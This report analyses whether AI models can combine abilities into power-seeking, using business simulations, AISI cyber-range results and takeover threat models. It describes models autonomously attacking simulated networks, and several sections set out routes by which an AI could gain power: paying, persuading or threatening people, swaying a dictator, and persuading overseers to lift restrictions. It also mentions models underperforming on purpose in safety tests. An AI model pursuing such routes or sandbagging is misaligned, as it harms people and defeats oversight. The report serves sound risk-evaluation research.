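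The model works by writing programs. It has 34 tools and a database whose 19 tables include orders, payments, cancellations and support requests. It uses the tools to set prices, buy advertising, fund research, add computing capacity, negotiate with large customers and post on social media. The 26 groups of customers differ in what they will pay and what quality they expect, which the model has to infer from who subscribes, cancels and complains. Spending takes effect at once, but the returns may come weeks later. Meanwhile, competitors improve their products and the economy rises and falls.

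The decisions therefore depend on one another, as a real manager's do. A lower price attracts customers, who overload the servers. The overload lowers quality and damages the company's reputation with related groups. Programming matters only for making better business decisions. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a program to estimate from past payments which customers would leave, and used it to forecast the coming week's income.

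Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. They also tested a simple program with no language model, which keeps prices fixed, focuses on a few groups of customers and adjusts computing capacity to recent use.

| | Final cash in best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple program | $15.8 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 |
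| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 |
| GLM 5.2 | $54,000 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 |

Only three of the 16 models ever finished with more money than they started with, and four went bankrupt in every run. Chen and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the highest attainable result is $2.2 billion. GPT-5.5 had $6.6 million partway through its best run, then lost nearly all of it. A model that could gain power but not keep it would likewise fall short of power-seeking capability.

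The simple program's win reflects less badly on the models than it seems to, because Chen and colleagues tried many settings of the program and reported the best, whereas each model had to learn about the market while running the company. A few rules are enough to follow a strategy already known to be good, but the models had to find one and then judge when to abandon it.

When Chen and colleagues cut the simulation to 50 days, no model finished with more cash than it started with. They take this to mean that models coordinate decisions poorly even when the goal is near. But a young company spends money before it earns any, so 50 days may have been too short to recover that spending.

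The scaffold also made a large difference. Chen and colleagues used a simple scaffold that erased the model's history at the start of each simulated week, keeping only the instructions and a file of notes the model wrote for itself. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Claude Code and Codex, the programming tools their developers sell, where they took far fewer steps per simulated day. A model that does poorly in one scaffold, even a popular one, may therefore still use its abilities together in another.

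### What holding a goal adds to a set of abilities

Holding a goal over time could count as another component ability, alongside persuasion and hacking. Models differ in it, training can improve it and employers will pay for it. On its *GPT-6 Astra* page, OpenAI writes that earlier models sometimes mistook a user's guidance partway through a task for a new goal and lost sight of the original request, and that GPT-6 Astra keeps track of the whole task. Vending-Bench comes close to measuring this ability alone, since the models of 2025 could do every part of the job but failed to keep doing them over a period of months.

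But a model may have every ability on the list and still be unable to use them together, however long the list is. Suppose a model can keep a vending machine profitable for a year and can break into a computer system in an afternoon. It has both persistence and hacking skill, but it may be unable to carry out a year-long plan that depends on hacking at the right moments. To do that, the model has to hold the goal while it uses its other abilities, and choose which to use next according to that goal. Holding a goal is a poor fit for a list of abilities because it unites the others.

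The models that failed lacked an accurate picture of their situation and the habit of checking it when something went wrong. That habit matters more in longer runs, where even rare errors add up. Remembering the goal is easier, because the scaffold can do it. Chen and colleagues' scaffold repeated the instructions every week, and the Vending-Bench software prompted a model to continue its mission whenever it stopped using tools. Persistence alone isn't enough. Claude 3.5 Haiku was extremely persistent in pursuing a refund for goods that had already arrived.

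The models that stayed on course with a vending machine did not all do so with a software company. GPT-5.6 Sol did well in both, but Claude Opus 4.7, which came third in the vending ranking, lost 93 per cent of its money in its best run at NovaMind. Claude Opus 4.8 did worse with the vending machine but more than doubled its money at NovaMind. Three runs per model is a small sample, and the results varied a lot, but the difference suggests that a model's ability to stay on course depends on how well it understands the particular business. Similarly, in the experiments on pairs of skills, practice at combining skills carried over only partly to new tasks.

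Coherence over long runs is therefore best understood as something a model needs in order to use its abilities together, and a model can have it in one field but lack it in another. The leading models now stay coherent when running a simple business, and the remaining differences in their scores come largely from ordinary skill at buying. In a complicated business, the best models stay coherent in some runs and go bankrupt in others. A plan to gain power over people would be more complicated still, and people would oppose it more deliberately than NovaMind's competitors oppose NovaMind. Chen and colleagues also left out raising money, security and legal compliance, all of which would matter to such a plan.

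### Real customers and suppliers

Simulated people may be easier to deal with than real ones. Chen and colleagues criticise Vending-Bench for this, because a supplier played by a language model may reward promises that no real firm would believe. They avoided this by having explicit rules decide almost everything, but rule-based opponents are limited to the tricks their designers thought of.

Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that Wall Street Journal reporters talked an AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock, and that it went bankrupt. A model that handles simulated suppliers well may still be easy for real people to manipulate when they have time and a motive. This would be a serious handicap for a system trying to gain power, because its opponents would have both.

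Models have also had more help in real businesses than in the simulations. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. The agents chose the products, prices and suppliers, while Andon Labs staff could restock the machines and help with orders for a fee, according to the company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Such help may prevent the early mistakes that ruined simulated runs, since staff would tell the agent if stock was missing from the storeroom.

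Even with help, larger businesses have done badly. An AI agent called Mona runs a café in Stockholm. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in. Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with an AI manager called Luna, was also losing money when a reporter visited in September. These are weak tests of management, because many small shops with human managers also lose money and nobody has run either business with a human manager for comparison.

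A dismissal at the San Francisco shop gives more evidence about coherence. In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had by then forgotten its own lateness policy and needed a reminder. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna had warned the employee repeatedly, and that people reviewed the dismissal and carried it out. It also notes that such agents have difficulty acting unless someone prompts them. The simulations hide this difficulty because their software prompts the model at every step. A developer can add the same prompting to a real agent with a few lines of code, but it is harder to make sure that the agent looks up its own rules when they apply.

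## Simulated network attacks that need many skills in sequence

Each model received one score for a whole year of running a simulated business, so a poor result could come from weak negotiating or weak coordination. Computer security allows a clearer comparison because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures security skills both one at a time and in long sequences.

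### Single tasks and whole networks

In a capture-the-flag task, a model has to find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. Each task tests a specific skill in isolation. AISI grades the tasks by difficulty, from technical non-expert to expert level.

A cyber range is a simulated network of many computers. The model has to reach a goal many steps away, and it may need what it learned on one machine to get further on another. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that the institute began to build its own ranges because capture-the-flag tasks were unrealistic and fairly simple, and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

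AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that this Anthropic model solved 73 per cent of the expert single-skill tasks. No model could complete any of those tasks before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

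The model failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never reached the industrial part, so we can't judge its skill with industrial systems from this failure. Tests of single abilities can miss a model's failure to combine them, but a test of a whole sequence can also leave an ability unmeasured if the model gets stuck before needing it.

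These ranges were easier to attack than many real networks because they had no active defenders and did not penalize a model for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Claude Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### A network with no planted way in

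AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted weak path for a model to find, and it follows many of the practices that security experts recommend.

AISI announced the first results in December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. These two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of runs. The table lists these results beside those from the earlier ranges, including AISI's later test of a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview.

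| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
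| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A model that succeeded in all twelve of its runs could still fail in others. If its true success rate were 78 per cent, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all twelve.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's reservations about the result. AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The network's machines had automated protection, but no person or AI system was watching for attacks and responding to them. One of the standard Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small, had no real users and, unlike those of most organisations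 today, did not rely on cloud services. The models only had to gain administrative control over one part of the network.

A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, so they skipped part of the sequence AISI had intended. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the mistake matters more for interpreting the absolute result than for comparing the models.

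The safeguards were disabled, so the result is a poor guide to what a member of the public could do with the models, but it is still good evidence of the models' capabilities. AISI noted that better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person steering the model could improve the results.

The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests the security skills of AI models, reports that the model had a success rate of only 52 per cent on evasion tasks and could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Zero Energy was well defended by the standards of earlier ranges, but its missing protection and older software may explain why the two tests had different results.

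Zero Energy still comes close to the definition of joint exercise, for a limited set of abilities. AISI gave the models only an objective, so they had to decide which skill to use and when. According to Zorz, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments, combined what they had learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Both are general-purpose models that people also use for office work. But every skill involved belongs to one profession. The network had no employees to persuade and no money to manage, whereas the business simulations tested persuasion and money management together but left out hacking.

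### Thirty-two steps in a row

A rough calculation for the 32 steps of The Last Ones shows how reliable a model must be to finish a long sequence. It makes the same harsh assumptions as the earlier calculation with 40 uses of abilities, namely that the steps are independent and the model gets no second chances. A model that completes each step with probability p then finishes with probability p to the power of 32, which is about 19 per cent at 95 per cent reliability per step and about 72.5 per cent at 99 per cent.

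By the same formula, finishing 3 attempts in 10 corresponds to 96.3 per cent reliability per step, and finishing 6 in 10 to 98.4 per cent. The success rate doubled between the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and an improvement of about two percentage points per step would be enough to produce that. With only ten attempts each, chance could also account for much of the difference.

In practice, a model that fails at a step can often try again. Let q be the share of failures that end the attempt, because the model does not notice the mistake, cannot undo it, or alerts a defender. After every other failure the model gets a fresh try at the same step. The chance of eventually completing a step is then

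p / (p + (1 − p) × q),

and the chance of finishing is this number to the power of 32.

| Share of failures that end the attempt | Chance of finishing at 95% per try | Chance of finishing at 99% per try |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19% | 72.5% |
| Half | 44% | 85% |
| One in ten | 85% | 97% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

Recovering from errors can thus make up for a lack of skill. A model that succeeds 95 per cent of the time and recovers from nine failures in ten does as well as one that succeeds 99 per cent of the time and recovers from half. The absence of defenders therefore matters a great deal, because few failures are final on a range where alarms have no consequences. If someone is watching the network, any failed attempt may be the last, and the same model's results move towards those in the first row of the table.

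The formula assumes that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first, which overestimates the model's chances if it lacks the skill or repeats the same misunderstanding. AISI's averages suggest that the steps of The Last Ones were not equally hard. If all 32 had been, a model that finished 3 attempts in 10 would have averaged about 12 steps in the other seven. Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 18. So the model seems to have completed the earlier steps fairly reliably and then reached a few that were much harder.

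More tries also use more computing. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on AISI's first two ranges. Each tenfold increase in the computing budget added roughly the same amount of progress, and the gains did not level off. Claude Mythos Preview was also still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens.

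McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied the same effect on seven sets of tasks, including The Last Ones and 71 capture-the-flag tasks. Newer models scored higher when they had large budgets, so a test with a small budget can miss part of the progress between generations. On the tasks outside cybersecurity, they also compared one long attempt with several shorter ones that used the same total budget. Several short attempts helped least where the model's earlier changes to its environment remained, as on a computer. There, a model that starts again loses earlier work it could have built on.

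### Better chaining or new skills

GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while its successor always did. The successor may have become better at putting skills in sequence, or it may have gained a single skill that the range requires. This matters for premise 5 because, if sequencing improved, a model can have all the necessary skills for some time before it can use them together, and tests of individual skills give little warning. If the successor instead gained a missing skill, it could combine the skills as soon as it had them all.

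Irregular tested both models on single tasks and on longer scenarios.

| Irregular's single tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

The differences were larger on the scenarios than on single tasks, but this may not reflect better sequencing. Small differences on single tasks can grow into large ones over a sequence even if a model combines skills no better than before. A model that succeeds at each task 85 per cent of the time would complete ten in a row about 20 per cent of the time, while a model that succeeds at each task every time would always complete all ten. The newer model's score of 100 per cent also means that the tasks were too easy to measure its full skill, which may have grown by much more than 15 points.

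The results on Zero Energy favour a new skill as at least part of the explanation. If GPT-5.6 Sol had all the necessary skills but combined them unreliably, it should have succeeded occasionally, unless it was very unreliable or had very few attempts. If it could not do one of the steps, it would fail every time, because a zero chance of completing any step makes the overall chance zero. That step could plausibly be working out new techniques by experiment, which AISI had not seen before. This is hard to classify because finding a new technique is a skill in its own right, but AISI's description of it includes combining what the models had learned on different systems.

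According to gentic.news, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview scored within three points of each other on AISI's expert single-skill tasks and completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, about equally often. We would expect this if single skills explained most of the result, but the comparison covers only two models with ten attempts each.

Irregular has also seen the opposite pattern. Its *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on individual tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, follow a branching plan or fix their own errors. Yuan and colleagues found much the same failures with string functions.

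An evaluator could separate the two explanations by starting the model at each step of a range in turn, with everything it would have learned by then already in its notes. Multiplying the success rates for the steps gives the expected rate for the whole range. If the model finishes about that often, single skills are enough to explain the result. If it finishes less often, it loses something in carrying out the sequence. Without such a test, the best reading is that both single skills and the ability to carry out a sequence improved between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and that a new skill explains the change from never finishing to always finishing.

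### Thresholds for one ability at a time

AI companies use test results to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Many set a separate threshold for each ability, so a model that reaches a given level in hacking, for example, triggers certain precautions. They did not design these thresholds for a danger that comes from several abilities together.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works to clarify what researchers mean by a loss of control over AI systems. It found no agreement on which abilities a system would need to cause one, which smaller abilities make up each of those, or how good a system would have to be at any of them. Researchers disagree, for example, on whether a system that spreads from computer to computer must be able to copy itself. Companies that set thresholds for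 AI research ability also measured different things. Anthropic asked whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and Google DeepMind asked how much AI had sped up AI development.

Stix and colleagues add that a combination of abilities could lead to a loss of control, and that there is no agreed way to account for this. Thresholds for individual abilities are unlikely to reflect this risk, since they do not usually account for how abilities compound, such as when a model has moderate levels of two abilities.

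Suppose a company tests hacking, persuasion and money management separately, and restricts any model that succeeds at one or more of them at least 90 per cent of the time. Model A scores 85 per cent on all three. Model B scores 95 per cent on hacking and 10 per cent on each of the other two. The company restricts B and releases A. But if a harmful plan needs each ability once, and success at one does not affect the others, A would carry it out 61 per cent of the time (0.85 cubed) and B less than 1 per cent.

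Separate thresholds for each ability can also miss the combined effect when either ability is enough on its own. Suppose a model can get into an organisation by hacking or by deceiving an employee, and each works 60 per cent of the time. If the model can try both and the two chances are independent, it gets in 84 per cent of the time, yet neither ability alone reaches a threshold of 80 per cent.

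The company could lower its thresholds. To keep the three-part plan's chance of success below 10 per cent, it would have to act whenever any score passed 46 per cent (the cube root of 0.1). This would restrict many harmless models, including one that was fairly good at managing money but could do nothing else on the list. Lower thresholds also don't measure how well a model combines its abilities, and multiplying the scores assumes that it can. A model that scored 85 per cent on every part might still fail at the whole, as the models trained on single string functions did.

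Thresholds for single abilities have one sound use. If every route to a harmful outcome requires an ability that a model clearly lacks, the model cannot produce that outcome, however good it is at everything else. This argument does not require a theory of how abilities combine, but it fails if there is another route, such as paying someone to do what the model cannot do itself.

A threshold can also refer to a combination of skills directly. OpenAI counts a model as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new attack from start to finish given only a high-level goal. Unlike the first condition, which concerns a single kind of skill, the second covers any mixture of skills that achieves the goal. AISI said that its results on Zero Energy support OpenAI's view that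 both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. But the threshold covers only cybersecurity, so a model that was moderately good at both hacking and persuasion could fall short of it and still be dangerous.

Because of these gaps, Stix and colleagues recommend that governments concentrate for now on factors outside the model: where people use it, which tools it can reach and what it has permission to do with them. This approach limits how a model can use its abilities together, even if nobody knows which combinations are dangerous. Stix and colleagues expect it to become less effective over time, because the restrictions also make a model less useful, and because a more capable system might persuade people to lift them or find a way around them.

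### Testing abilities together

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of eight properties that theorists consider important for a loss of control, including persuasion, strategic deception and autonomous replication. They asked whether each study measured the property it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its result would hold outside the experiment. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome.

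They also object that the evidence treats the properties largely in isolation, when one may depend on another. For instance, a model cannot reliably underperform on purpose in a safety test unless it can tell that it is being tested. The studies also leave out harmless abilities, such as searching the web or running code, that a model might need to use the dangerous ones. Separate tests could therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk. Irregular holds that single-task tests underestimate it, but the failures it describes would often make them overestimate it, because a model that passes every such test but cannot combine the tasks is less dangerous than its scores imply.

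Uuk and colleagues do not combine their eight ratings into one rating, because nobody has a validated model of how the properties combine. The threat models they surveyed treat the properties as necessary for a loss of control, but nobody knows whether having all of them would be sufficient.

The review's clearest example of the gap between component skills and a complete task is autonomous replication. One of the two studies it rated found evidence that models could replicate themselves, while the other tested a range of component tasks and found that models fell short. Neither study required a model to keep copies of itself running without human help while obtaining resources and avoiding detection. All the evidence in the review comes from models available by mid-2025, so the ratings are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, but the criticism of the method does not depend on which models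 the researchers tested.

Zero Energy has some features of a better test, since the models had one goal, a large budget and no instructions about which skills to use. A test of a wider combination would also have to make the abilities depend on one another. If a model could reach the goal by hacking alone, its success would not show whether it can also persuade. Evaluators could check this by removing one tool at a time, such as email, and seeing whether the model still succeeded. They would need scores for the separate abilities in the same model, to find out whether it does better or worse than those scores predict. They would also need opponents who notice failures and respond, because the chance of finishing depends heavily on how many failures the model cannot recover from.

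The seven abilities that Bengio and colleagues list have 120 combinations of two or more, even before counting different levels of each ability, so nobody could test them all. Evaluators would have to begin with specific accounts of how a system might gain power and test the combinations those accounts require. They would also have to keep testing single skills, because these tests are easier to run and help explain why a long attempt failed. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* recommends both kinds of testing, with harder single tasks to replace the ones that models now nearly always solve.

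Realism is the hardest requirement to meet. A model can attack a simulated network without hurting anyone, but a realistic test of persuasion needs real people, and a realistic test of gaining power would need something worth controlling. Uuk and colleagues suggest that researchers may never be able to responsibly run highly realistic tests of the most dangerous properties. If so, the lack of strong evidence would reflect the limits of safe testing and give little reassurance about what a model can do.

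## A proposed AI scientist that cannot hack or persuade

Nobody can test every combination of abilities, so a developer might prefer to leave some abilities out of a system. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith considers an AI system skilled at a specific kind of scientific research but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy. He thinks it would be much less dangerous than a system skilled at all of these, and about as useful for curing cancer.

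The scientist is still an APS system, with agentic planning and strategic awareness, but its other skills are narrow. Carlsmith expects this narrowness to make its behaviour easier to predict and correct. It would also find it harder to gain, keep and use power, so it would have more reason to cooperate with people and make do with what they gave it. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) similarly argue in *On the creation of narrow AI* that acting independently in the world takes a wide range of skills, so a collection of narrow tools may carry less risk of people losing control.

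The claim about curing cancer depends on people doing the rest of the work. A drug typically takes about ten years to get from early discovery to clinical results, according to *AI公司竞相布局生命科学，但药物研发的赢家可能仍是大型制药企业* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. AI can speed up the search for promising molecules, but a drug company still has to test them on cells, animals and patients and get approval from regulators. It already employs people to do this, so an AI scientist that negotiates badly could leave the negotiating to them and lose little of its usefulness.

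### Specialised and general systems in the economy

Carlsmith gives two economic reasons to expect specialised systems. First, developers can optimise a system more heavily if it has only one function. A phone's torch, camera and speakers, for example, are worse than the best separate ones. Second, human economies benefit from dividing work among specialists, and developers can fit an AI system to a single task much more closely than they could fit a person.

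General systems have advantages too. Employers value breadth in some people, such as chief executives, generals and researchers who know many fields. Carlsmith treats this as only suggestive, because a machine need not copy the worker it replaces. For example, farmers have broad skills, but agriculture can be automated without building a robot that has all of them.

Flexibility is a better reason. A factory with specialised robots may have to replace them when it changes its product, while general robots could switch to the new work. General systems are also easier to coordinate. Three separate assistants for email, appointments and travel might book a flight that clashes with a meeting, which a single assistant handling all three would avoid.

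Finally, one general system can be cheaper to create and store than many specialised ones. People carry a phone instead of a separate torch for this reason, and most find the phone's light good enough, though a torch is better. For AI models, the saving comes mainly from sharing the cost of training among many customers. Running a general model may cost more, because a coding assistant built on one has a great deal of knowledge that no programmer needs, as Michaud and colleagues point out. A customer with one large, unchanging task might do better with a small specialised model.

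### Broad training before narrow work

Carlsmith takes another argument for generality from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who in 2020 distinguished two ways of building capable systems. Developers can train a system separately for each task, which works where they can collect a lot of data. Ngo expected this approach to produce excellent self-driving cars, and thought it might automate most tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. They can also train a system on broad data and rely on it to apply what it has learned to new tasks.

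Ngo thought some jobs would need the second approach. A chief executive's decisions depend on the industry, the company's culture, its competitors and how all of these will change over decades. Nobody can simulate this well enough to produce training data, and there are far too few chief executives to learn from directly. Carlsmith adds that designing a good railway system is another task with little data. He also points to GPT-3, a 2020 language model that OpenAI trained to predict text of all kinds before anyone trained it further for specific tasks such as coding.

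This argument applies even if every customer wants a specialist. In Carlsmith's analogy, if flammable wood is the cheapest material for tables, manufacturers have an incentive to use it, even if buyers would pay just as much for fire-resistant tables. Likewise, a cancer laboratory may not want an AI scientist that can persuade people, but may get one because broad training is the cheapest way to produce a good scientist.

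Michaud and colleagues used small neural networks to test whether learning a narrow task can require broader training. Each network received 64 bits and four switches that each selected a different group of four bits. It had to work out whether the selected bits contained an odd or even number of ones. In the narrow task, all four switches were on, selecting 16 bits. Of 40 networks trained on this task alone, none learned it within 2 billion examples. When the training also included each group of four by itself, 27 of 40 learned it, usually within 200 million examples.

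The successful networks probably worked out whether each group was odd or even and then combined the four answers, so they never had to handle all 16 bits at once. Practice on the combined task was not enough without the separate skills, whereas the models in the earlier string-function experiments had practiced the separate skills and still could not combine them.

Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived, and they note that developers can train self-driving cars without a broad collection of text. The extra training in their experiment also consisted of parts of the narrow task, so the result supports teaching an AI scientist the chemistry and statistics that its research builds on, but not salesmanship. Leaving salesmanship out is difficult, though, because general text, which has so far been the best source of broad ability, contains all three together.

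Developers could still train a model broadly and then remove the unwanted skills. Michaud and colleagues found this difficult in their small networks, where different skills often shared the same neurons. Adding a training penalty that favoured sparse connections helped to separate the skills.

### Specialised products in 2026

Leading developers do offer specialised AI products, and biology is a good field for examining them because Carlsmith's example comes from it. In April 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a language model trained on common biology workflows. Ars Technica's *OpenAI starts offering a biology-tuned LLM* (2026) contrasted it with the more generic science models of most large technology companies. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) calls GPT-Rosalind "our specialized model for life sciences research", and since September eligible organisations anywhere in the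 world have been able to apply for access.

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is specialised only in that it has extra training. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) says the company took GPT-5.5, its general model, and trained it further on biological data. Outside biology, the two have comparable abilities. The system card puts GPT-Rosalind-5.5's hacking skills at or below the level of GPT-5.5. That limit is high, since GPT-5.5 sometimes completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network. OpenAI trained both models to refuse harmful hacking requests, but a model that refuses to hack may still be able to.

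The extra training improved the model's biology by a few percentage points.

| OpenAI's test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 27.5% | 25.1% |
| Genomics and quantitative biology | 21.6% | 20.4% |
| Applied life sciences research | 63.4% | 58.8% |
| Predicting how changes affect laboratory experiments | 63.2% | 55.8% |

The specialised model also used 31 per cent fewer tokens on the genomics test, which makes it cheaper to run. These gains are useful for a drug company but small compared with what the general model could already do. In Carlsmith's analogy, the phone's torch is nearly as good as the separate one. The results don't show how good a model would be if OpenAI had trained it on biology from the start, because GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had all the benefits of GPT-5.5's broad training.

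The specialised model is less restricted than the general one in the answers it can give. OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and does not use automated monitors to block unsafe answers as the model produces them. The main safeguard is to give access only to approved organisations, which makes misuse by outsiders less likely but does not narrow the model's range of abilities.

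Anthropic's Claude Science, launched on 30 June 2026, is a different kind of narrow product, because its specialisation lies mostly in the software around the model. It is a workbench that connects to research databases, runs code, displays protein structures and keeps a record of the work. 虎嗅网 compares it to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to 衡宇 (2026), in *OpenAI抢滩AI制药*, Anthropic has also reported that Claude produced more than 300,000 protein designs in 64 hours in a search for molecules that bind to a scorpion toxin, and that experiments have confirmed 17 of them.

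Google's AlphaFold has narrow abilities. It predicts the structures of proteins and how biological molecules interact, and Google's sister company Isomorphic Labs builds on it to design drugs, but AlphaFold does not plan a research programme. Carlsmith gives classifying proteins as an example of a task that seems to need neither agentic planning nor strategic awareness. In December 2026, Google also released MedGemma 2, a model that developers can use to process health records and medical literature (Hughes, 2026, *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers*).

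None of these products matches Carlsmith's scientist, which plans with an understanding of power but cannot hack or persuade. AlphaFold cannot hack or persuade either, but it performs only one step of research. GPT-Rosalind can do longer pieces of research, but it also has the general abilities of GPT-5.5. Michaud and colleagues described the same pattern across the industry in 2025, when the best systems in any field were general ones and most specialised models were general models with further training, with some notable exceptions.

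Commercial demand is also broadening the work these systems do. In October 2026 OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio, which builds AI agents that help drug companies manage drug development (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio*). The agents plan tasks, track progress, predict delays and help teams work together, and OpenAI intends to add them to its Rosalind platform. A drug company could leave this work to its staff, as Carlsmith's example assumes, but evidently some companies will pay to automate it too.

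Premise 3, that developers find it cheaper to train one general model for many jobs, therefore holds well for language models in biology. It is weaker for clearly defined tasks with plentiful data, such as predicting protein structures. Carlsmith also expects strong incentives to make the most advanced systems more capable, so even if a developer built a narrow AI scientist, a safety strategy that relies on limited abilities could become obsolete.

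### Danger from a single ability

Carlsmith also doubts that narrow systems would always be safe. Coordinated specialists can act as one general agent, so the group may lack a weakness that each system has. Carlsmith adds that a specialist might be dangerous by itself, such as a hacker that copies itself onto other computers, a scientist that designs a new virus, a system that controls automated weapons, or a manipulator that sways an election.

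The second example is a problem for his AI scientist, because the same ability may make it both useful and dangerous. Cancer researchers modify viruses to attack tumours, so some of their knowledge would also help someone design a harmful virus. OpenAI puts GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in the "High" category for biological and chemical risk, one level below "Critical". The safety of a narrow AI scientist therefore depends heavily on its field.

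All four examples involve serious harm, but causing harm is different from gaining and keeping power over people. A virus can kill people without putting its designer in charge of anyone. To gain power from it, the designer would have to threaten to release it, convince people that the threat was real and survive their response. A system that swings an election puts a politician in office, and then needs that politician to keep cooperating. The self-copying hacker may be very hard to remove, but it controls computers and would need a further step to control people. The system with automated weapons comes closest to power, mainly because someone has already given it the weapons.

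A single ability is more likely to be enough when other people already hold power. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of an AI that persuades a dictator to further its aims in exchange for technological or political advantages. Because the dictator already has an army and a treasury, the AI needs very little besides persuasion and enough planning and understanding of politics to know what to ask for.

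### Abilities that can replace others

It is more accurate to say that there are several routes to power, each requiring its own set of abilities, than to assume, as the argument's first premise does, that a system needs every ability on a single list. Suppose there are two routes, one requiring planning and persuasion, and the other requiring planning, hacking and managing money. A system that lacks only persuasion can still take the second route, and one that lacks only hacking can still take the first. To block both routes, a developer would have to leave out at least one ability from each, for example by omitting planning, or by omitting both persuasion and hacking.

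Even this may not be enough, because a system can sometimes obtain an ability it lacks. Carlsmith notes that an AI could get people to work for it through payment, promises, persuasion or threats. It could get money by stealing, investing, selling goods and services, or winning influence over rich people. The table shows what these exchanges could supply and what a system would still need to use them.

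| Missing ability | Possible replacement | What the system still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Pay or persuade a skilled person to do it | Money or persuasion, and a way to find someone discreet |
| Persuasion | Pay people, threaten them, or hire a spokesperson | Money, or something to threaten them with |
| Managing money | Hire an adviser, or live on gifts from supporters | Enough judgement to notice fraud |
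| Scientific research | Hire scientists or steal their results | Laboratories, time and a way to recognise good work |
| Planning | Follow someone else's plan | Enough judgement to choose a good plan and change it when it fails |

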